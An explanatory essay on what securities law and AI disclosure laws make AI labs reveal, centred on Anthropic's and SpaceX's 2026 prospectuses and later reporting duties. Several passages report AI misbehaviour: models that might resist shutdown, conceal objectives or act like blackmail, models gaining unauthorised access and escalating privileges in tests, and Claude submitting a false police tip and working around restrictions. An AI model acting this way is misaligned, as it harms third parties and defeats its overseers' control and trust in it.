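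The same report showed that Amazon had bought $15 billion of OpenAI shares and had promised, subject to conditions, to buy $35 billion more if OpenAI met certain milestones or listed in the United States. OpenAI therefore had a large financial incentive to list, and it had no duty to disclose that incentive itself.

Amazon reports what matters to its own shareholders. It disclosed $364 billion in long-term contracts not yet fulfilled, mostly for AWS, but didn't say how much of this came from Anthropic. Alphabet disclosed much less about its own Anthropic stake, according to *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* (2025).

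In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees for the first two months, to use the Colossus data centres built by xAI. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced the passage, including the term that lets either side cancel on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) based the figure in its headline on the full three years. Because of the 90-day exit, Anthropic was committed to only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion. The $45 billion figure shows how much computing Anthropic expected to need, and the $3.75 billion figure shows how much it would owe if its business collapsed.

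*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the research newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, counted 999 filings in the SEC's public database that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026. Anthropic made none of them. Most came from investment funds and other investors, but some gave details of Anthropic's contracts. For example, TeraWulf, a data-centre company, reported a 20-year lease to Anthropic of about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky.

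Partners differed a lot in whether and where they named the lab. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt raised to buy chips for Anthropic, which it called "a customer" in its SEC filing but named in its press release about the financing. CoreWeave announced a multi-year computing deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's 2026 filings. Google's deal with Anthropic, one of the largest, appeared only as part of Google's total backlog of cloud orders. Because materiality depends on the size of the company that files, a lab's deals with its largest partners can be the hardest to see.

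These filings also covered labs' costs and investments much better than their sales, because suppliers and investors report their own dealings with a lab, while Anthropic's customers had little reason to tell the SEC what they paid for Claude.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, can order a company to hand over information whether or not it is listed. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its staff published a report a year later. *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* summarises the report as finding that the companies' deals combined ownership stakes and shared revenue with multi-billion-dollar commitments to buy cloud computing, and gave the cloud providers some control and exclusivity rights. The post argues that companies should disclose such terms in standard filings, without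 a special investigation. The limits of the FTC's study support that case, since it was a single study that took a year, and the law forbids the agency to publish trade secrets it obtains this way.

### Laws written for AI developers

California, New York and the European Union have passed disclosure laws about the models themselves, which apply whether or not a lab is listed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its main duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)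 reports, and the state amended it to follow California's law more closely. The amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful.

| Law | What a lab must publish | What it must report to officials | Maximum penalty | In force in December 2026? |
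|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks of using models internally, to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Safety incidents within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No, from 1 January 2027 |
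| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A summary of the content used for training | Technical documentation on request and, for the most powerful models, serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

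The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. OpenAI took in $1 million in revenue about every 40 minutes in 2025. The EU could fine it at most 3% of that year's revenue, or roughly $390 million.

Before these laws, labs voluntarily published safety frameworks and system cards, which are reports on how a new model performed in tests, and they could leave out whatever they liked. California now requires much of this reporting. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, somewhat like the ban on misleading investors. However, the state's attorney general enforces California's ban, and the public can't sue for the penalty.

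The public doesn't see everything that labs report, either. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its emergency office will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. The state's AI safety law, SB 53, also defines critical incidents narrowly. The definition covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that substantially raises the risk of catastrophe. An AI system could break into another organisation's computers without meeting either description. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI that year. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

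Nobody outside a lab has to check what it publishes under SB 53. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that developers write most of these disclosures themselves and argues that their risk reports tend to underestimate threats. California has passed laws to accredit and register AI auditors, but it does not require labs to hire one. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend whether the state should require it.

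### What none of these sources supplied

Three days after Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus, Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, tried to reconstruct the company's finances from public sources. The reconstruction was detailed on funding and computing contracts, but Smalera could not say what it cost Anthropic to serve its customers, how revenue divided among its products, whether a few customers provided most of it, or how its run rate related to revenue under standard accounting rules. The OpenAI leak included that company's cost of serving customers for 2024 and 2025, which was 57% of revenue in 2025, but OpenAI did not have to disclose the figure for 2026.

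A private lab also didn't have to publish a list of its main owners, what it paid its executives, or its business dealings with its own directors. Because the financial sources contained little about safety and the AI laws don't require financial accounts, an outsider could not learn how much a lab spent on testing its models for danger compared with making them more capable.

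## What the listing prospectus made Anthropic and SpaceX reveal

Anthropic disclosed most of this missing financial information on 26 October 2026, when it published its Form S-1. SpaceX had published its own in May, covering xAI as well as its rocket and satellite businesses. Investors can sue either company for damages over material misstatements or omissions in these filings.

### From first draft to first trade

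SpaceX sent the SEC *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1* (2026) on 30 March and *Confidential Draft Submission No. 2* (2026) on 7 May. SEC staff comment on such drafts by letter, but the SEC does not release the letters to investors until at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect. For Anthropic, that means mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

*Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings at which it pitches its shares to investors. Anyone can then compare the versions and see what changed after SEC staff read them.

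| Step in 2026 | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First confidential draft | 30 March | 1 June |
| Public filing | 20 May | 26 October |
| Earliest date for a road show | 4 June | 10 November |
| First public amendment | 1 June | 2 November |
| First day of trading | 12 June | 19 November |

SpaceX moved about as fast as the rule allows. It filed publicly on 20 May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and launched its IPO website 15 days later. Anthropic spent nearly five months in the confidential stage, compared with seven weeks for SpaceX.

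After the public filing, a company keeps amending its registration statement until it is ready to sell shares. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that a first amendment usually answers SEC staff comments or updates the accounts. Anthropic's first amendment updated the accounts. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. A day later it priced 980 million shares at $83, which brought in a third more than 825 million shares would have at the middle of the estimated range.

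By default, a registration statement takes effect 20 days after filing, even if SEC staff haven't finished reviewing it. Companies avoid this by adding a standard paragraph to the cover that postpones the effective date until the SEC agrees to it, as Anthropic did in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This gives the staff much of their influence, since the SEC may not agree to a date if the company leaves their questions unanswered.

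The company also has to be careful what it says in the meantime, because the law treats almost any attempt to interest investors in the shares as an offer. Before the public filing, it may sound out large institutions in private, but otherwise it can do little more than announce its plans. Anthropic (2026) announced its plans on 1 June under Rule 135, in a notice that gave no price or number of shares. After the public filing, the company may pitch the shares and hand out the preliminary prospectus, but it can't accept an order until the registration takes effect. Other written sales material counts as a "free writing prospectus" and normally has to go to the SEC too. SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026) covered its IPO website. When Playboy ran an interview with Google's founders days before Google's IPO in 2004, Google had to add the whole interview to its prospectus.

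Under the rules, a company can still talk about other things. In September, when Anthropic had already submitted its draft prospectus to the SEC, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay of nearly 4,000 words calling for a slower pace in frontier AI. Reuters had meanwhile obtained the draft, and Anthropic declined to comment on it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

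### Liability without intent

Section 11 of the 1933 act is the main reason companies write a prospectus so carefully. If a registration statement, on the day it takes effect, contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled, people who bought the shares can sue. They don't have to prove intent or, in most cases, show that they read the document. The 1934 act's ban on fraud also covers interviews and blog posts, but private investors suing under it must prove that the speaker lied or was reckless.

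The company has almost no defence once a buyer has proved a material falsehood. Its directors, the officers who signed, the underwriters and the auditors can escape liability by showing "due diligence", meaning that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document was true. Directors and underwriters may rely on the auditors for the audited accounts unless they had reason to doubt them. The auditors are liable only for the part they certified.

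In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), the court held that underwriters must verify what management tells them. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, had sold bonds with a prospectus that overstated its sales and orders. The underwriters had asked management sensible questions but had not checked the answers against the company's contracts and minutes. The court held them liable, along with an outside director who had joined the board shortly before the sale and relied on his colleagues. Underwriters' lawyers now ask for evidence behind nearly every factual sentence, which is tedious but probably does more for accuracy than the SEC's own review.

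Section 11 limits what a buyer can recover. Someone who bought an Anthropic share for $111.50 in the first trade, sold it at $60 and then sued could claim at most $23, the difference between the $83 IPO price and the sale price. Defendants can reduce that amount by proving that something else, such as a general fall in the market, caused part of the loss. If the shares became worthless, claims on all 1.127 billion of them would total at most $93.5 billion, the amount paid for them in the IPO.

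### What Anthropic's accounts showed

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million a year later and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The quarterly figures for 2026, which Rijo took from the filing and its first amendment, show how fast it was still growing:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
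|---|---:|---:|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | –$1.67 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | –$0.57 billion |

The first row equals the half-year total minus the second quarter. Revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third. Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. These interim accounts are unaudited, so the auditors are not liable for them under Section 11, but the company, its directors and its underwriters are.

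The accounts also let outsiders check Anthropic's run rate for the first time. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion, which fits the run rate of more than $65 billion reported for July.

Anthropic's filing reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but that figure is a poor measure of how the business performed. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, attributes about $72.4 billion of the loss to changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments, the same kind of charge that swelled OpenAI's loss for 2025. Day-to-day operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, though Anthropic attributed the improvement partly to the timing of payments. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still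 had $131 billion of it.

Reporters disagreed about what computing cost in those six months. Franzen gives $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives $12.1 billion, of which $2.4 billion went to serving customers and $9.7 billion to research. Franzen's figure fits the accounts better. Anthropic also spent $6.3 billion on staff, sales, marketing and partnerships, which would bring Kahn's total to $18.4 billion, more than the company's operating expenses of about $17 billion. Perhaps the $9.7 billion is the whole research budget, including salaries. If the $2.4 billion is right, serving customers cost about 15% of revenue.

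### $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic has $131 billion in hand, enough to pay this year's bills without an IPO, but its future commitments are much larger. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that Anthropic left its total computing commitments blank when it first filed, with "more than $" followed by an empty space. Reporters added up the contracts described elsewhere in the document and got as much as $750 billion. A week later, Anthropic filled in the blank with about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That total equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. One equipment lease accounts for $125.2 billion over five years.

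Customers have promised Anthropic far less. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to Kahn. Customers who pay by usage supplied 80% of first-half revenue, and many can cut back or leave with little notice. The $10.8 billion understates what Anthropic is likely to earn because it excludes most usage-based sales. But Anthropic owes much of the money for computing regardless of its sales, and it warned that missing some payments could put it in default on other agreements. Smalera had tried to piece the computing contracts together in June but could not have found this default risk in any supplier's filing.

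Several companies have more than one role in Anthropic's business. Amazon and Google supply computing, own shares and sell access to Claude, while developing their own models. Microsoft supplies computing and bought shares in November. SpaceX rents data centres to Anthropic and competes with it through xAI. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Microsoft and SpaceX are also among the customers on which Anthropic depends for a large part of its revenue. Outsiders knew parts of this from the partners' filings, but Anthropic now had to describe these relationships itself, because the sums are large enough to be material to it.

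Anthropic also had to disclose its troubles with the government. The Federal Trade Commission had sent it a demand for information in October, and the company was challenging the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to allow some military uses of its models. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

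### What Anthropic told investors about dangerous models

Companies list the ways an investment could go wrong under "risk factors". In Anthropic's prospectus, this section took up 93 of 335 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at 69,800 words. The next longest in a selection of technology IPOs, from the quantum-computing company Quantinuum, had 50,400 words, and Meta's had 15,600. Anthropic's section is unusually long, but CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, one of the economists who measured the decline in IPOs, as saying that long lists of risks are common.

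Anthropic told investors of concerns, some raised "within our organization", that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not put proper safeguards in place. It said its most capable models had already shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

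In its prospectus, Anthropic said that models might resist being shut down, hide information or act in ways "resembling blackmail". They may also recognise when Anthropic is testing them, which the company called a "significant limitation" on its ability to judge whether they are safe. Nolan adds that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives.

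Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. Investors had to take that on trust, since auditors check accounts and nobody had certified this statement. But Anthropic was now making it in a document covered by Section 11.

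The passages on research may matter most. Claude writes a "large and growing share" of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore sabotage the work meant to catch it, or plant flaws in the training of its successors. Anthropic said progress could outpace its ability to evaluate new models. According to Mowshowitz, it also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it could "close the loop" by having AI improve AI with less and less human help.

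In the November amendment, a week after the first filing, Anthropic added a sentence saying it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for adding safeguards as its models grow more capable. Rijo notes that reaching this point would trigger extra safety rules. Because liability under Section 11 depends on what the document says on its effective date, a company that learns something important in the weeks before that date has a strong reason to add it.

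In the draft that Reuters reviewed, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and its financial returns uncertain, but did not disclose what it spent on that work. Elsewhere, it had voluntarily reported that safety work used about 6% of the computing power that went to AI research in one sample week in July. The figure excludes salaries. Safety research is hard to separate from ordinary product work, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Anthropic could still have said where it drew the line, as companies do for other figures they define themselves.

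### SpaceX on xAI and Grok

Risk factors took up about 38 of the 277 pages in SpaceX's prospectus, and they had to cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. The warnings about xAI mostly concerned lawsuits and regulators. Reuters (Satter, Wang and Dastin) reported that SpaceX told investors about allegations that people had used its AI products to make non-consensual explicit images and sexualised images of children. SpaceX added that inquiries into such allegations could lead to it losing access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past".

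*SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* describes the filing's warnings about Grok, xAI's chatbot, whose "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes produce raunchy images or speech with fewer safety filters. By December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which could relate to Grok's images. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) adds that the company listed AI laws in the EU, California and New York as risks.

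SpaceX's section was shorter but arguably more useful on harm already done, because it put a monetary figure on the problem. Anthropic's filing describes possible catastrophes that no one can price. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such "existential extremes", which implies that SpaceX did not, although it also trains frontier models. The difference may reflect a real disagreement about the danger. Anthropic has also built its reputation on safety, so critics could easily have attacked a filing that left out what its chief executive says in public.

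SpaceX restated its past results to include xAI and the social network X because Musk had controlled all three companies, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The restatement lets investors compare one year with the next, but it also combines a young AI lab's finances with those of established businesses.

Some investors wanted SpaceX to disclose more. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked how SpaceX had decided that it did not need to test for impairment, a significant and unexpected fall in the value of something it owns. SOC was waiting to see whether SEC staff had asked the same question in their letters, which the SEC publishes too late to help anyone who buys in the IPO.

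### The December 2025 list

Almost a year before Anthropic filed, a research group called the AI Disclosures Project published *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist*, a list of what it thought the company should disclose. The list ranges from ordinary accounts to what Anthropic trains its models to optimise. The group argued that existing SEC rules required most of these disclosures, if the SEC was willing to say what is material for an AI company.

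In the table, "none reported" means Franzen, Mills and Ortutay mention no such disclosure in their accounts of the filing. This is good evidence that the disclosure was not prominent in the 335-page filing, but weaker evidence that it was absent.

| Item on the list | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| Three years of accounts | Yes |
| Long-term purchase commitments | Yes, with a total from 2 November |
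| Reliance on suppliers that are also investors | Largely: named suppliers and large sums |
| Copyright settlement and lawsuits | None reported, though Form S-1 requires a description of material lawsuits |
| Active users and business customers | Partly: more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year, 1,900 worth $1 million and about 250 worth $10 million |
| Volume of use and its growth | Revenue only: customers' spending had grown about ninefold in a year |
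| Use by region and by model | None reported |
| Developers and apps that depend on Claude | None reported |
| Safety incidents | Partly: individual cases |
| Rates of refusals and attempts to defeat safeguards | None reported |
| Benchmark results and reliability over time | None reported |
| What training optimises for | None reported |
| Commercial trade-offs in safety filters | General warnings that competition could outpace safeguards |
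| How Anthropic makes money from Claude | Partly: 80% from usage-based sales |

The filing gave detailed information about money and contracts, where SEC forms and accounting standards specify what a company must disclose. It revealed much less about how the models work, where a company largely decides for itself what is material.

Some of the missing items would add little to a prospectus. Labs already publish test results in system cards, and a count of refusals means nothing without knowing what people asked for. The request about training is more serious. The AI Disclosures Project wanted to know, for example, whether Anthropic trains Claude to encourage longer conversations because they bring in more revenue. Investors would care because customers may leave a product that wastes their money, and anyone who talks to Claude would care too. A company can reasonably keep its training methods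 secret from competitors, but it could still tell investors whether it rewards a model for increasing usage.

### Too many warnings, or the wrong ones

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", treats misaligned models as a fairly ordinary problem, and fills the rest with boilerplate. The wording supports the first complaint. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", which attributes the worry to various people without saying whether the company shares it. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Under the *Basic* test, which weighs probability against magnitude, a risk of that size is plainly material, and an investor might reasonably want to know whether management believes in it.

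The length of a risk section is poor evidence of candour, because lawyers have good reasons to include warnings anyway. A specific warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that a forecast misled them, so adding one has little downside and can spare the company a large liability. Companies going public depend more on these warnings because a statute that protects many listed companies' forecasts doesn't apply to IPOs. Anthropic even warned that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation".

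Warnings protect a company much less once the harm has happened. Facebook told investors in its 2016 annual report that misuse of users' data could hurt its business, but Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already misused it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that shareholders could sue over such wording, and the Supreme Court later dismissed Facebook's appeal without deciding the question. That case arose under the 1934 act, but a company drafting a prospectus faces the same problem. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and SpaceX's remark about lost markets is worded similarly. Readers can look for phrases like "have been" in the 93 pages of warnings to find harms that have already happened.

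In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing covers harm to other people only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. He compared the filing with his own register of 103 AI risks and the people who bore them. He found that it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, the loss of ability in people who rely on AI too much. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering the technology's harms to everyone else.

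The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. Chakravorti's examples include a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI, neither of which Anthropic had reason to list as its own risk. Congress also designed the prospectus for people deciding whether to buy shares. Adding every social harm would lengthen an already long document, and only people who bought shares could still sue under Section 11.

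His proposal for a separate document avoids that problem, and Delaware law already requires a weak version of it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. At least every two years, it must give its shareholders a statement on how it has served that purpose and the people its conduct affects. It does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it to. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures on this subject so far describe effort rather than results.

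## What a listed company must keep reporting

A prospectus describes a company on a single date. Once the shares are trading, the 1934 act requires the company to file reports every year, every quarter and after certain major events.

### The forms and their deadlines

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Form 10-K | 60 to 90 days after the financial year ends | Audited accounts, the business, its risks and lawsuits, and management's account of the results |
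| Form 10-Q | 40 or 45 days after each of the first three quarters | Unaudited accounts and updates to the 10-K |
| Form 8-K | Usually four business days after the event | A specified major event |
| Proxy statement | Before a shareholders' meeting | Candidates for the board, executive pay, dealings with insiders |
| Form 4 | Two business days after a trade | Share dealings by directors, senior officers and anyone who owns more than 10% |

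Newly listed companies get the longest filing deadlines. Anthropic's prospectus included accounts up to September, so its next accounts will come in its first 10-K, due by 31 March 2027. Its first 10-Q will follow in May.

The SEC sets in advance the events that a company must report on an 8-K. They include signing a major contract outside the ordinary course of business, changing auditors, losing a chief executive and discovering that past accounts were wrong. Most events on the list concern money or control of the company.

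The proxy statement explains what executives' bonuses depend on, so it can show whether a lab pays its leaders for safety as well as for growth. Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* reports that the SEC wants to require companies to detail pay for fewer senior officers and list fewer perks.

Form 4 discloses an insider's share trade within days, but not the reason for it. If a lab's chief scientist sold most of her shares soon after finding a serious flaw in a model, the public would learn of the sale but might never learn of the flaw. Trading on material nonpublic information is illegal, but many executives sell under plans they set up months earlier, so the timing of a sale often means little.

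### No private briefings for favoured investors

Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000, prohibits a listed company from giving material news to selected investors first. If a senior official deliberately tells an analyst or fund manager something material, the company must tell everyone at the same time. If the official discloses it by accident, the company must publish the information promptly, usually within 24 hours.

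The SEC alleged that AT&T broke this rule in 2016. AT&T was about to miss analysts' revenue forecasts, and its staff allegedly phoned about 20 research firms and shared internal figures to get the analysts to lower their forecasts. The company paid $6.25 million in 2022 to settle the case.

As a private company, OpenAI was free to give its investors a revenue figure of $70 billion, and later one of $50 billion, without telling the public about either. A listed company could share such figures privately only with investors who had agreed to keep them secret, and those investors could not lawfully trade on them.

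Regulation FD covers disclosures to market professionals and to shareholders who are likely to trade, but not to officials, journalists or outside safety testers. A listed lab can therefore brief the White House about a dangerous model without telling its shareholders.

### Where a safety problem could appear

Four parts of the 10-K could carry information about AI safety.

In the legal proceedings section of its reports, a company describes its material lawsuits and any cases it knows a government agency is considering. It may leave out a claim for damages worth less than 10% of its current assets (cash and anything it expects to turn into cash within a year). Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand before its IPO. If all of that counts as current assets, the company could leave out a claim for $13 billion, although accounting rules might still require a note in the accounts. The SEC sets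 a far lower threshold for environmental cases brought by a government, but not for cases about AI. A company must report such an environmental case if the penalty could reach $300,000, or a higher figure of up to $1 million that the company chooses.

The risk factors work much as they do in a prospectus, and each 10-Q must add any material changes.

In management's discussion and analysis, executives explain the company's results and describe any known trend or uncertainty reasonably likely to materially affect those results. A lab that expected to hold back its best model for six months because it couldn't make it safe would probably have to discuss the lost revenue here. This may be the most useful of the four parts, because it covers what managers already know.

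The newest part, added in 2023, covers cybersecurity. A company describes how it protects its own systems, who on the board oversees that work, and whether past attacks have materially affected the business. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would belong here, but a model's unintended behavior on someone else's website fits less well.

### When a company may stay silent

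Under *Basic*, even a listed company may withhold a material fact unless a form requires it or the company's other statements would be misleading without it.

The Supreme Court went further in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). It held unanimously that investors could not sue for fraud over a pure omission, even if the company had a duty to disclose. They needed a half-truth, a statement that the missing fact made misleading. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not mentioning that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child saying he had dessert. Macquarie owned tanks that stored high-sulphur fuel oil. It did not discuss how its business might be affected by a rule the United Nations shipping agency adopted in 2016, which would ban most ships from burning such fuel from 2020. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers had given up storage contracts,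 and its shares fell by about 41%. Investors argued that management's discussion should have covered the rule.

Investors have weaker rights to sue over a company's later reports than over its prospectus, because Section 11 lets them sue over required facts that a prospectus leaves out. The SEC can still punish an omission from a 10-K or 10-Q.

Nasdaq, where Anthropic and SpaceX are listed, has a broader rule. A listed company must promptly disclose material information that would reasonably be expected to affect its share price, except in unusual circumstances. As written, the rule comes close to a general duty to disclose, but investors can't sue to enforce it, and an exchange has little reason to expel a fee-paying company for disclosing late.

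### The false tip to Philadelphia police

An incident from 2026 shows how these rules would treat a small but worrying failure. On 18 July, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, where Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about a real unsolved murder.

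Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or "submit anything destructive". But none of the instructions ruled out sending a form. The tip said its author recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The notification email went to a spam folder and no officer read it. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

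That report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), said such cases had "minimal real-world impact". It also described models using a software flaw to run commands on a server and accessing data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to "persistence", a tendency to work around a restriction instead of stopping.

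Anthropic was still private, so it did not have to file an 8-K. Suppose it had been listed and had to weigh probability against magnitude, as *Basic* requires. The false tip had already happened, so only its consequences were uncertain. Say there was a 1% chance that the tip alone would cost Anthropic $1 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The expected loss would be $10 million, less than a thousandth of 1% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company, and almost any lawyer would call that immaterial.

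The calculation changes for the incidents as a group. If there was a 5% chance that they revealed a recurring behavior in Anthropic's models that would eventually cost the company a tenth of its value, the expected loss is 0.05 × $150 billion, or $7.5 billion. These probabilities are invented, and part of the difficulty is that the company would have to choose its own in private. Still, an investor has a much stronger claim to hear about the pattern than about the tip.

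A finding that the pattern was material would not by itself have produced an 8-K, because none of the compulsory items fits:

| Item of Form 8-K | What triggers it | The police tip |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05, cybersecurity | A material incident that endangers the company's own systems or data | Claude used a public form on someone else's site |
| 2.06, impairment | A material fall in the value of an asset | No asset lost value |
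| 5.02, departures | A director or senior officer leaves | Only if someone had left over it |
| 7.01, Regulation FD | The company uses an 8-K to publish news it gave to selected investors | Only if Anthropic had briefed them |
| 8.01, other events | The company thinks investors may want to know | Optional |

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the SEC adopted in July 2023, requires a company to report a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material. The company must make that judgment "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The report must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The company can postpone the report if the US attorney general decides that publishing it would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

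The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers the company's own systems, so a listed bank would have to file a report if hackers stole its customer records and the loss was material. If a lab's model broke into that bank, the bank might have to file a report, but the lab might not.

The deadline under Item 1.05 runs from the day a company judges an incident material, which can be later than the day it discovers the incident. If the rule had covered the matter Anthropic reported to the police, and Anthropic had judged it material on the day of discovery, the deadline would have been 2 October, five days before the company told the police. Anthropic said it contacted the police as soon as it finished its technical review. If it had made its judgment then, on 7 October, the deadline would have been 14 October, after its voluntary report came out.

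The government responded outside securities law. On 9 October the White House told all AI companies that they must report and fix security incidents involving their models (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). One reason was that Claude had also submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department. The White House called the requirement a national security obligation but specified no penalty for ignoring it (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). For incidents like this, the order is broader than anything in the 8-K because it applies to private labs as well as listed ones.

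### Warning about something that has already happened

Facebook's shareholders sued the company for describing a harm that had already happened as something that might happen. Alphabet, Google's parent, faced the same kind of claim over a flaw in Google+, its now-closed social network.

In March 2018 Google discovered a flaw that had let outside app developers see details that users had marked as private. The flaw had existed since 2015 and may have exposed up to 500,000 accounts. Google fixed it but did not disclose it. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators and invite comparison with Facebook, which was then in the middle of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned in its latest 10-K that privacy failures could damage its business. In its next two 10-Qs, in April and July, it told investors that its risk factors had not materially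 changed.

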